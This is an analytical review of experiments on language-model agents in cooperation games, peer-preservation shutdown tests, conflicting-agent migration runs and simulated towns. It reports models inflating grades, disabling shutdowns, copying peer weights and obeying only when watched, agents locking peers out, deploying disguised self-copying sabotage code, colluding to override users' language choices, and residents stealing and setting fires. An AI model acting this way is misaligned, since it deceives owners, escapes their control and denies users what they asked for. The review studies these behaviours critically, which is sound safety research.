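Punishment lowered the final contribution at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas among people it adds about 12. The comparison is a little unfair because even the least generous model gave 8 tokens without punishment, so none had room to rise by 12. The 7B model gave more without punishment than people do with it. Still, every model had some room to increase its contribution.

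At three of the six model sizes, agents punished generous peers more. With the 1.5B model, a player that gave ten tokens more than another received about six more punishment points on average. Only the 32B agents clearly punished low contributors more. Revenge does not explain the punishment of generous peers, because being punished in one round was barely correlated with punishing others in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). The 1.5B and 14B agents also punished generous peers more in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Teo suggests that agents simply punish the most conspicuous contributor. However, the 7B agents punished low contributors more in the first round, and Teo warns that the finding about whom agents target is unstable.

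The 32B model punished roughly the right players and still gained nothing, so punishing the wrong players can't be the whole problem. The students in Zurich usually gave more after a punishment, but Teo's agents did not. Each agent seemed to pick a contribution that suited the general type of game and then keep to it, or drift upwards, whatever its peers did, and punishment cannot deter a player that behaves this way.

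The instructions may also be partly to blame. The contribution prompts that Teo publishes mention neither the punishment stage nor any punishment already received. If the agents saw nothing else, they could tell only from their lower earnings that a peer had punished them.

### Groups with nobody to punish

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran nearly the same game with open models from several families, again up to 32B parameters. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 53 per cent of the endowment, or about 10.6 tokens. Contributions also fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Punishment may not have caused the falls, since agents may punish more when contributions are already falling.

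The median model's agents spent 2.5 tokens a round on punishment, which took another 7.5 from their targets. Each agent therefore lost about 10 tokens a round on average, compared with the 12 it would have gained if everyone had cooperated fully.

Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished anybody. This doesn't show that they tolerate free-riders, because no agent in either group contributed less than the others. Every agent running on Qwen3-8B contributed everything, and every agent running on Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half. Games among copies of one model generally have this weakness. Most of the language models also had less free-riding to correct than people do. Of the eleven models with enough data, only one contributed less at the end than at the start, whereas people's contributions usually decline. In the same software, the contributions of a simple rule-based player that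 matches what others give fell from 48 to 7 per cent of its endowment.

Bin Tareaf's version of the ultimatum game is a better test of how agents treat an offender. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who rejects a low offer therefore gives up points to punish the proposer. When Bin Tareaf presented a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, Qwen3-14B rejected those below about 25, although it never punished its equals in the public goods game.

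Other models distinguished less between fair and unfair offers. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, while Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly all of them, including an even split, so they would punish a peer that had done nothing wrong.

In the ultimatum game, the responder is also the victim. *Outraged AI* (2025) removes the victim's motive by giving the choice to a bystander, who watches one player divide 30 points with another and can wipe out the divider's earnings at a cost of 0 to 9 of its own 10 points. The study concludes that language models put emotion before cost when they enforce fairness. If so, they may keep punishing when it isn't worth the cost, as Bin Tareaf's heaviest spenders seem to have done.

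### Choosing to live under sanctions

A group may enforce its rules better if its members chose to live under them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group with sanctions and one without. Each agent had 20 tokens and could put them into its group's pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent, and the members shared it equally. In a group of seven, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it gives, so free-riding is more tempting than it was in Zurich.

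Members of the sanctioning group could also spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens spent per agent per round (estimate) |
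|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini (high setting) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, the opposite of what people did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence.

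Agents can punish a fair amount even when the ratio is low, though, so the last column estimates how much they spent on punishment. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, agents that contribute g tokens on average should earn 40 + 0.6g a round. Llama-3.3-70B agents should therefore have earned 51.2 tokens, but they earned 46.8. The difference of 4.4 tokens corresponds to about 1.1 tokens spent on punishment per agent in each round.

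Llama-3.3-70B thus punished slightly more than o1-mini. Its ratio is so low because each agent also spent about 18 tokens a round on rewards, which roughly cancelled out across the group.

GPT-4o's ratio of zero is not evidence of tolerance either, because none of its agents ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, the researchers' threshold for a free-rider. The o1-mini agents free-rode 69 per cent of the time, but they mostly chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them. One reasoned that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

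The paper's title attributes this to reasoning, but the results do not show that reasoning itself makes agents worse at sharing work. The two o1 models in the study free-rode far more than the older kind of model, but o3-mini at its medium setting always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. Two of the five reasoning set-ups, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, had only one run each.

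### What talk and past games change

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four different models in each group: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The game had ten rounds, and punishing another agent lowered the punisher's own score by the usual amount. They told each agent in the prompt that its sole objective was to maximize its own score.

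When the agents could exchange non-binding messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent of the endowment, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

Payoffs may not have fallen in the groups that talked. In a second version of the game, the pot was multiplied by four, so each agent earns 80 tokens a round when all four contribute everything, or 800 over ten rounds. But the reported payoff for groups that talked and contributed everything is 480, which is the total for six rounds. If the talking groups also played only six rounds in the first version, they earned about 21 tokens a round, compared with 18 for silent groups over ten rounds. In that case, talking raised payoffs per round.

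The second version also does not test free-riding, because an agent gets back a full token for each one it gives and so gains nothing by holding back. Madmoun and Lahlou tested GPT-4o and o1-preview only in this version, where talking raised the models' cooperation rate from 0 to 100 per cent. This result shows that talking helps agents coordinate, but not that it stops them from exploiting one another.

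In their written reasons, three agents weighed the costs of punishment against later benefits, as the theory assumes, but they reached different decisions. A DeepSeek agent punished a peer for giving 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, and called this "a worthwhile investment". A Qwen agent also faced a peer that had given 10, but chose to wait rather than spend 10 tokens to take away 30. A Mixtral agent held back because punishment might start "a cycle of retaliation".

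Punishment could also backfire. Another Qwen agent complained that its peers had punished it heavily even though it had contributed about as much as they had, and it gave nothing in the last round.

Madmoun and Lahlou also had some groups play simpler games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson for the agents to use in the next. These groups earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for groups with no earlier games. Groups that played the same earlier games but received bland lessons, such as advice to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. The content of the strategic lessons therefore caused the damage. Agents learned from them that defecting at once was best in a three-round game, and applied this to a ten-round game in which they could punish. An agent that keeps notes on a bad team may likewise distrust a good one later.

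### One greedy member and a shared resource

In a shared-resource game, agents take from a common stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake, and a disruptor takes too much. GovSim, a set of such games that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets agents negotiate in words before each decides how much to take. In early tests, smaller models used up the stock without trying to.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) used GovSim to test how one disruptive member affects a group of four. They used a separate set of prompts to plan the disruptor's behavior and revise the plan after each round. Some disruptors were openly greedy or seized resources first, while others lied, made threats or hoarded in a panic. Each game lasted at most 12 rounds.

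| Model | Rounds survived with four cooperative agents | Rounds survived with one disruptor | Share of catches that were too large, with one disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77% |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues say that cooperative groups were perfectly stable, but this was true only of the two GPT models. Mistral-7B groups ran out of the shared resource after one round with or without a disruptor, so we can't tell from these runs how they respond to one.

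The study measures what happened to the stock, but not how the other three agents responded. The last column shows the share of catches that were excessive. If all four agents take something each round, the disruptor makes a quarter of the catches, so it cannot push that share above 25 per cent by itself. Without a disruptor, cooperative GPT-4.1-mini agents never took too much, but with one the share was 34 per cent, so at least some of the others must have taken too much as well. They may have increased their catch, or kept to their usual catch while the stock shrank and the safe amount fell. The share for GPT-5-mini is low enough that the disruptor could have been the only agent taking too much.

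The other agents had few good options. They could protest or change how much they took, but taking less would leave more for the greedy member, and taking more would hurt everyone. Kulshreshtha and colleagues include one disruptor that takes more as a punishment. In a sample plan, it warns the others for six rounds, and once somebody takes more than 8 units, it takes 40 units every round from then on, a strategy known as grim trigger. This disruptor did the least damage of the six kinds because it acted only after a breach, but when it did, the innocent members lost their fish too.

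Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let members of a simulated fishing village fine one offender. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed and the lake emptied faster. That result comes from agents that follow fixed rules, so it is evidence about the game and not about language models.

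When Gupta and colleagues ran the village with language models, they left punishment on throughout and varied whether agents could vote on a common rule and whether they could see their peers' results. Villages with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those that only saw their peers' results lasted about 18, and those that only voted lasted 27. Agreeing on a rule seems to have helped more than seeing how others did. Because punishment was always on, this comparison can't show whether fines helped. The study's list of settings also puts the punisher's cost at zero, so agents may have been able to impose fines at no cost to themselves.

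In a lake where fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit of 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. A short game was not necessarily a sign of greed, because the game also ended as soon as one villager starved, and cautious groups sometimes caught too little. In one DeepSeek-R1 village, the agents themselves came to support sanctions, and by round 50 their common policy set a strict range of fishing effort "with penalties".

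### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. Teo described the same sanction as a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". The choice of word made a large difference, but there was no consistent difference between harsh and neutral words. With the 14B model, final contributions were 5.92 tokens when the prompt used "points" and 10.70 when it used "punishment", a gap more than twice as large as the effect of adding sanctions. With the 7B model, contributions were slightly higher with a "fee" than with no sanctions. Because changing one word can reverse the sign of the effect, the result is weak evidence about a model's disposition.

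Changes to a prompt that add no information can still affect how much a model cooperates. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate dropped by 58 percentage points. Presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to the public good by 21 per cent of the endowment. But Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini behaved broadly the same after Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a story, so larger models may be less sensitive to such changes.

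Agents also need to know whom to blame before they can retaliate. Teo's prompt promised punishers anonymity, which makes the lack of retaliation less surprising. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents a memory of five rounds but changed every player's label each round, so no agent could track a repeat offender. Madmoun and Lahlou showed agents the full history of contributions and punishments, and one of those agents worried about a cycle of revenge.

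A longer game makes punishment more worthwhile only to agents that think ahead. Teo's 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, but the smaller models contributed the same amount either way. Even the 32B model almost always kept contributing in a round labeled as the last in the prompt.

Larger models keep a shared resource going for longer, but they don't consistently punish more or less than smaller ones. In Teo's experiments, models tended to punish generous peers at 1.5B and 7B parameters but not at 3B, though part of this pattern may be noise.

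### Whether stronger models would punish

The models in these experiments are either small or date from 2025 and earlier, and the most capable agents of 2026 could behave quite differently. Two results give some hint of how. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which larger models, unlike Qwen 2.5, defect in the last round of a game with a known end. The only model in Bin Tareaf's set trained to reason was also the only one to respond correctly when he changed the ultimatum game so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points. It rejected nearly all offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

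Small models punish carelessly, but capable models that follow payoffs this closely should stop punishing generous peers, since that costs tokens and discourages the contributions they benefit from. They should also respond when a peer punishes them. But they may punish too little, because they can save tokens by leaving punishment to others (second-order free-riding) and have no reason to punish in a last round. The Gemini agents that Yao and colleagues tested did stop punishing in the last round.

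A sharper test would put one scripted free-rider among agents that contribute, tell everyone who punished whom, and vary how many tokens it takes to punish. Agents that calculate their own gain would punish less as that number rose and would stop in the last round. Agents that punish out of something like indignation would keep punishing in both cases, as the students in Zurich did in their last round. It would also help to let agents report the free-rider without spending tokens, because most real agents can do that, and an agent that refuses to spend tokens on punishment may still be willing to send a message.

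## Shielding a peer from being shut down

An agent that lost tokens in one of these games could earn more in the next round, but it could not recover from being shut down for good. Some companies now have one agent assess whether another is working well enough to keep. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave language models this kind of job and found that the models often protected the other agent without being told to.

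The study is a 2026 poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* says it appeared in the journal *Science* on 2 April 2026, which is probably a mistake, since Rogelberg (2026) still called it a working paper a day later in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*. The first version covered seven models, and the conference version adds Claude Opus 4.5.

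### What the researchers measured

Each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In some tasks, it assessed another agent's work, and company policy was to shut down any agent whose grade was too low. The other agent deserved its bad grade because it had lost money all year or gotten too many answers wrong. In other tasks, the model moved or deleted files on a server that also held the other agent's weights. In both kinds of task, doing the work faithfully would eliminate the other agent.

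The model also had a record of its past dealings with the peer, summed up in a trust score out of 10. The score was 9.5 for a friendly peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a hostile one. By default the two agents shared a model name, so a Gemini agent dealt with another Gemini agent.

In a second preprint, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the same team set out how they measure four kinds of protection.

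| Kind of protection | What the researchers count | What they subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated assessment | The model gives failing work a passing grade | The rate when nobody has mentioned a shutdown |
| Disabled shutdown | The model turns off the company's shutdown rule | Nothing |
| Obedience only when watched | The model leaves the peer running, without openly refusing, when it believes nobody is watching | The rate when it believes the company is watching |
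| Rescue | The model moves the peer's weights to a server where they will survive | Nothing |

Suppose a model passes a peer's failing work in 40 of 100 runs when a failing grade would get the peer shut down, and in 15 of 100 when it would not. Its score is 25 per cent, because it would probably have given the other 15 lenient grades anyway. The figures for disabled shutdowns and rescues are not corrected in this way, so they include any actions a model took by mistake or out of ordinary caution. In one task, for example, the company asked the model to delete files but did not forbid it to copy them first, and a careful administrator might well have kept a copy.

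### Covert protection and open refusal

The paper's headline rate of "up to 99%" is an extreme case. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of runs. Gemini 3 Pro rescued a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of runs, and TechRadar's *Researchers find top AI models will go to extraordinary lengths* reports that it disabled shutdowns at a rate of 95 per cent. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni* reports that GLM-4.7 mostly gave misleading assessments.

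Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly. It called the shutdown "unethical" and "harmful", argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 also tended to refuse. The other models mostly acted covertly. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that she did not know why Claude Haiku differed.

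After an open refusal, the owner knows that the peer is still running and can shut it down some other way, whereas an owner who receives an inflated grade has no reason to look further. The models don't divide neatly into honest and dishonest ones. Potter and colleagues found some misaligned conduct in all eight, including both Claude models. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* gives two examples in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rescued a peer on its own initiative and then mentioned the rescue in its closing summary to the user.

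Having a peer also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of runs with a peer, compared with 1 per cent without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner". Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats protecting oneself and protecting others as separate stages of misalignment, but these results suggest that the two are linked.

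### A peer with a hostile history

The hostile peer is the closest the study comes to a disruptor. Gemini 3 Flash tried to disable the shutdown of such a peer in about 15 per cent of runs, according to both Lifeboat Foundation's *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* and Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*. It protected a peer with a bad history about 85 per cent less often than a friendly one. All of the first seven models still gave hostile peers some protection.

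The model's notes described how the hostile peer had behaved in 47 rounds of simple economic games. It had contributed at most 10 per cent of its endowment in a public goods game, made very unequal offers when dividing a dollar, and consistently defected in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers used games because games had nothing to do with the assigned task. The peer's selfishness had therefore not harmed any work it shared with the model, and shutting it down would not have protected the model from anything. The peer's poor performance in the assessments doesn't explain the drop in protection, because the friendly peer performed just as badly.

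A peer that deletes the model's code gives the model a much better reason to want it gone than a peer that is selfish in unrelated games. Selfishness alone removed most of the protection, so deleting code would probably remove more, but the study did not test this. It is also unclear how much of the remaining 15 per cent was protection, because the figure includes every disabled shutdown, whatever the reason.

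### Replications

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the statistically significant parts of the study on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history. In most tasks, models again protected friendly peers more than hostile ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. With 50 runs, chance alone can move a rate by up to about 14 points in either direction, so the replication is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

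Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed something in the service. This makes the best-known figures, 99.7 and 15 per cent, less reliable, since both come from that model.

The replication provides some evidence that models do not protect peers by mistake. In 99 per cent of the Kimi K2.5 runs with misconduct, a classifier judged that the model had noted the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and justified ignoring them. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so. In the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more, so the behaviour does not seem to require a highly capable model.

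Training may change how a model protects its peers without making it do so less often. The replication followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misconduct changed little (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent), but rescues fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate at which the model obeyed only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A developer who tested only for rescues would have thought that training had removed two-thirds of the misconduct.

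A separate study with a different design also found agents protecting each other. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) names Hagendorff, of Stuttgart, as its leader. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that, across 17 models, agents sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. The researchers had only told the agents to explore their environment, so a shutdown would not have interrupted any assigned job. The agents intervened more often when the shutdown seemed final and less often when the other agent was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it.

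Giving the agents an unrelated task almost stopped the sabotage. Agents busy with their own share of a project may therefore rarely go out of their way to save a peer. But sabotage rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown, and a reviewer whose grade decides whether a peer is shut down is in a similar position.

### Objections and replies

John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised by the results. He said in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* that models learn from human data and people tend to protect one another, so apparent loyalty may be imitation. Potter replied that the name "peer-preservation" refers to an outcome and that her team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect peers. Song added that the practical problem is the same whatever the mechanism. She is right about the owner's safety, since an inflated grade misleads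 the owner either way. But the mechanism matters for predicting how a model would treat a disruptor. A model that imitates stories about loyal colleagues might treat a disruptor as harshly as those stories usually treat traitors.

Models may also protect peers because they are reluctant to harm anyone, including other agents. Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) describes how safety training against causing harm might also make models reluctant to delete a working AI partner. Potter's team considers both this explanation and what they call "AI solidarity". The replication favours general reluctance over solidarity. It replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score, and found no significant difference in how often four models protected the two, though it could have missed a moderate one. Solidarity among AI agents also has limits. Barkley's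 *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) describes a start-up's simulation in which agents voted to "kill" one of their own.

Models might also rescue a peer's weights simply because the weights look valuable to the company. The second preprint examines this with a control that replaces the weights with a customer database, and with a forced choice in which the model has room to save either the peer's weights or the files of an equally trusted human colleague. In some runs, models made room for both by moving other files. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer records that the company was required to keep. A model acting only to protect the company's assets would be unlikely to do that, but a single run is weak evidence.

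Critics also told Axios that the results may reflect how the researchers built the scenarios. The notes each model read contained little besides its relationship with the peer, a strong hint that the relationship matters. Song responds that her prompts never stressed the importance of completing a goal. This avoids a known problem with earlier tests of self-preservation, in which Google DeepMind found that sabotage almost disappeared once such language was removed. Her team also repeated the rescue tasks in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that developers use in ordinary work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often rescued its peer there too. These runs used realistic software but kept the same story and notes. Further variations used the names of real AI companies, replaced the games with small talk about weather and astronomy, and dropped a passage that encouraged the model to act without asking permission.

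The models may have suspected a test. In 16 of about 400 runs with the developers' tools, agents inspected the supposed weights and found that the file was almost all zeros. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result, but a model can suspect a test without opening any files. Some models behaved worse when they read that nobody was watching, which suggests they weren't sure that they were being watched.

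### Sparing a peer without approving of its conduct

The researchers' scoring of inflated grades shows that a model can protect a peer without thinking well of its work. The score counts only the extra leniency a model shows when a bad grade would lead to a shutdown. A model with a high score must therefore have failed the same work more often when a bad grade would not shut the peer down, so it could recognize bad work and was willing to criticize it in those cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's demand for an appeal is similar, since one can ask for a fair hearing for a peer whose work is poor.

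An agent that will not shut down a disruptor might still warn others about it, report it or block it from shared files. AI Village agents voted to exclude GPT-5 from a game, which is much less severe than deleting it. Potter's scenarios offered no such intermediate options, so the high rates of protection in them don't show that agents would tolerate a disruptor.

They do show how a severe penalty can make a report less reliable. The models that inflated grades falsified the information the owner needed to decide. An agent asked about a disruptor might do the same if it expected an honest answer to get the disruptor deleted. (An agent that goes easy on a peer because it expects the same favour in return has a different motive.) An owner could reduce this risk by suspending the accused agent while a person investigates. Hagendorff's results somewhat support this idea, since his agents interfered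 less when a shutdown seemed less final.

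## Force, withdrawal and truce when agents obstruct one another

In the shutdown experiments, a model could spare its peer without giving anything up. But when agents' users want incompatible things, each agent can finish its task only by undoing another's work, so the agents disrupt one another even though each is following its user's instructions.

### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment based on behaviour of this kind that it had seen in real use. It started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. Each agent had to migrate this backend to a different language from the others, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, the agents did not know about one another. Each run lasted four hours,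 and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out by taking away their access |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refuse to go on |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Unsettled | None of these happens within the four hours |

Mythos 5 groups reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and Mythos groups mostly settled within two hours.

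Force and passivity can leave the users with the same result, in which one language prevails and two users don't get what they asked for. But an agent that withdraws can still tell its user what happened and resume work if the user insists.

### From obstruction to escalation

When agents found that something was interfering with their work, those on every model quickly assumed that their peers were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their peers' work. Some disabled their peers' accounts or wrote programs that kept shutting down their peers' software. Some disguised their own programs as harmless system tools or as another agent's work, and some of the sabotage code could copy itself.

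When an agent assumed that a peer was hostile, the assumption soon became true. If the agent retaliated against an innocent peer, that peer had good evidence that it was under attack, and its response seemed to confirm the first agent's suspicion. Disguises could make matters worse in a group of three, because the victim might retaliate against the wrong agent.

An agent that expects to win also has an incentive to fight. Suppose an agent values getting its language adopted at 1, would win a fight with probability p, and would lose c in time and damage by fighting. Its expected payoff from fighting is p − c, compared with 1/3 if the three agents drew lots. Evenly matched agents each have p = 1/3, so all three do better by drawing lots. An agent gains by fighting only if p is greater than 1/3 + c, for instance because it can lock the others out before they react. A lockout is more tempting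 than a fine in a public goods game because the target can't retaliate in the next round.

One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away its peers' access. It recognised that this was "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the service unusable. A quick lockout might well be the lesser harm if those were the only options, but the agent could also have stopped and asked a person. The Python version already existed, so waiting for an answer need not have done much damage.

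### How some groups made peace

Groups that stopped fighting usually did so after an agent recognised that its peers had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Agents then apologised in shared documents or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and it had "behaved badly".

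The clean-up probably did more than the apology to make peace possible. An agent can apologise and keep fighting, but one that removes its own sabotage gives up an advantage, and its peers can check that it has done so. The underlying problem is that somebody still has to choose a language. The agents have no authority to make that choice, so calling in a person deals with it.

Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how consistently they consider their peers' wishes and likely reactions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. That explanation is plausible, but each group consisted of copies of one model, which tend to act alike. A model might reach far fewer truces with a peer that keeps attacking, so we can't infer from the 98 per cent figure how Mythos 5 would treat a stubborn Opus 4.6 agent.

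The figure also includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent won by forcibly locking out its peers, then restored their access and made a truce. Anthropic notes that these models often succeeded in locking out their peers before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. Restoring access after winning is good evidence that the agent changed its attitude. But the agents that regained access had just learned that their peer could remove them again, so they may not have negotiated freely. An owner would want to know about the lockout in any case, because an agent had disabled accounts it had no authority to disable.

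### Peace by tournament

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to build the backend in each language, compare the versions' performance and adopt the winner. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to do well. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

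A contest like this lets the agents stop fighting without any of them having to regard it as surrender. It also produces a working backend and a comparison that may help the users. If the fight had continued, all three might have ended up with nothing usable.

But the losing agents gave up a choice of language that belonged to their users. A user may want Go because the staff know it and will have to maintain the code, and a speed test doesn't measure that. The contest was also less fair than drawing lots, which would have given each of the three users a one-in-three chance. If Rust was almost certain to win, the other two users had almost no chance.

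By this report's definitions, the tournament comes close to collusion, because the agents enforced their own rule over the orders they had been given. It is a mild case because the losers gained only an end to the fight, whereas the sellers who fixed prices in another of Anthropic's experiments did so for profit. Still, a user who had asked for TypeScript would get a Rust backend, and their agent would treat the choice as settled.

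The contest would have been acceptable if the agents had used it only to prepare a recommendation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* proposes that each person have an agent that learns their views, deliberates on their behalf and then returns to them for revision. The agents in the tournament skipped the last step. They could have kept the Python version running, sent their users the results and waited. That would have been slower, but a language migration can usually wait for a reply.

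### Thieves and arsonists in a simulated town

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a much longer experiment by their company, the start-up Emergence AI. It ran five simulated towns of ten residents each for 15 days. Residents needed energy to survive, and recharging required credits, which they could earn, give away or steal. They could also punch each other and set buildings on fire. They could file a complaint against an offender at the police station or propose a sanction at the town hall. Sanctions needed 70 per cent of the votes and could include deleting a resident.

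In each town, all the residents ran on the same model, except for one mixed town with three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's first account, gives these totals for one representative run of each town.

| Model | Crimes | Residents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about four days) |
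| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

These totals are rough. In the later paper, Akkil and colleagues count 237 offences in the mixed town, and attribute 28 fires to one resident in one part of the paper and 56 in another. The residents' instructions also encouraged conflict. They called violence and theft criminal, but listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain "influence", which every resident had to maintain. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict". The towns are therefore better evidence of how models differ under this pressure than of how often agents turn violent in ordinary work.

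In the Grok town, residents retaliated when attacked. On the first day Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back within the same minute. About an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened to put a bounty on Flora. By the end of the day, five residents had committed offences. Residents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so a punch couldn't kill anyone. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that the Grok agents were too busy hurting each other to earn energy. The GPT-5-mini agents also ran out of energy, but with hardly any violence.

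The Gemini residents never voted anyone out, although they committed more crimes than all the other towns combined. With ten residents, a removal needed seven votes, so any four could block it by withholding theirs. A town with many offenders may therefore be unable to expel any of them. Complaints were not always reliable. One denied thefts that the logs confirm. Another truthfully reported that a resident had stolen five credits and set a fire, but an AI classifier that screened the residents' actions for deception marked it as a fabrication. An owner who relied on that classifier would get honest witnesses into trouble.

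Residents of the mixed town removed an aggressor, a Gemini agent called Mira, but only with its help. Mira accounted for 102 of the 237 offences in the later count, and Flora, another Gemini agent, for 114. According to SAN, the two had labelled each other romantic partners before they began setting fires. Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after governance and relationships in the town had broken down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". If Mira's vote was decisive, the other votes were not enough to remove it, so the episode is weak evidence that a town could expel an aggressor that wanted to stay.

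### What mixing the models changed

The company's broadest claim, which it bases on the mixed town, is that safety is a property of the whole group of agents and that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its peers. As evidence, it reports that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one.

The later paper shows that one of the two Claude agents, Kade, retaliated against another agent, Flora, only after repeated provocation. Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. Kade didn't rob other agents or burn buildings, so it hadn't simply adopted Flora's conduct.

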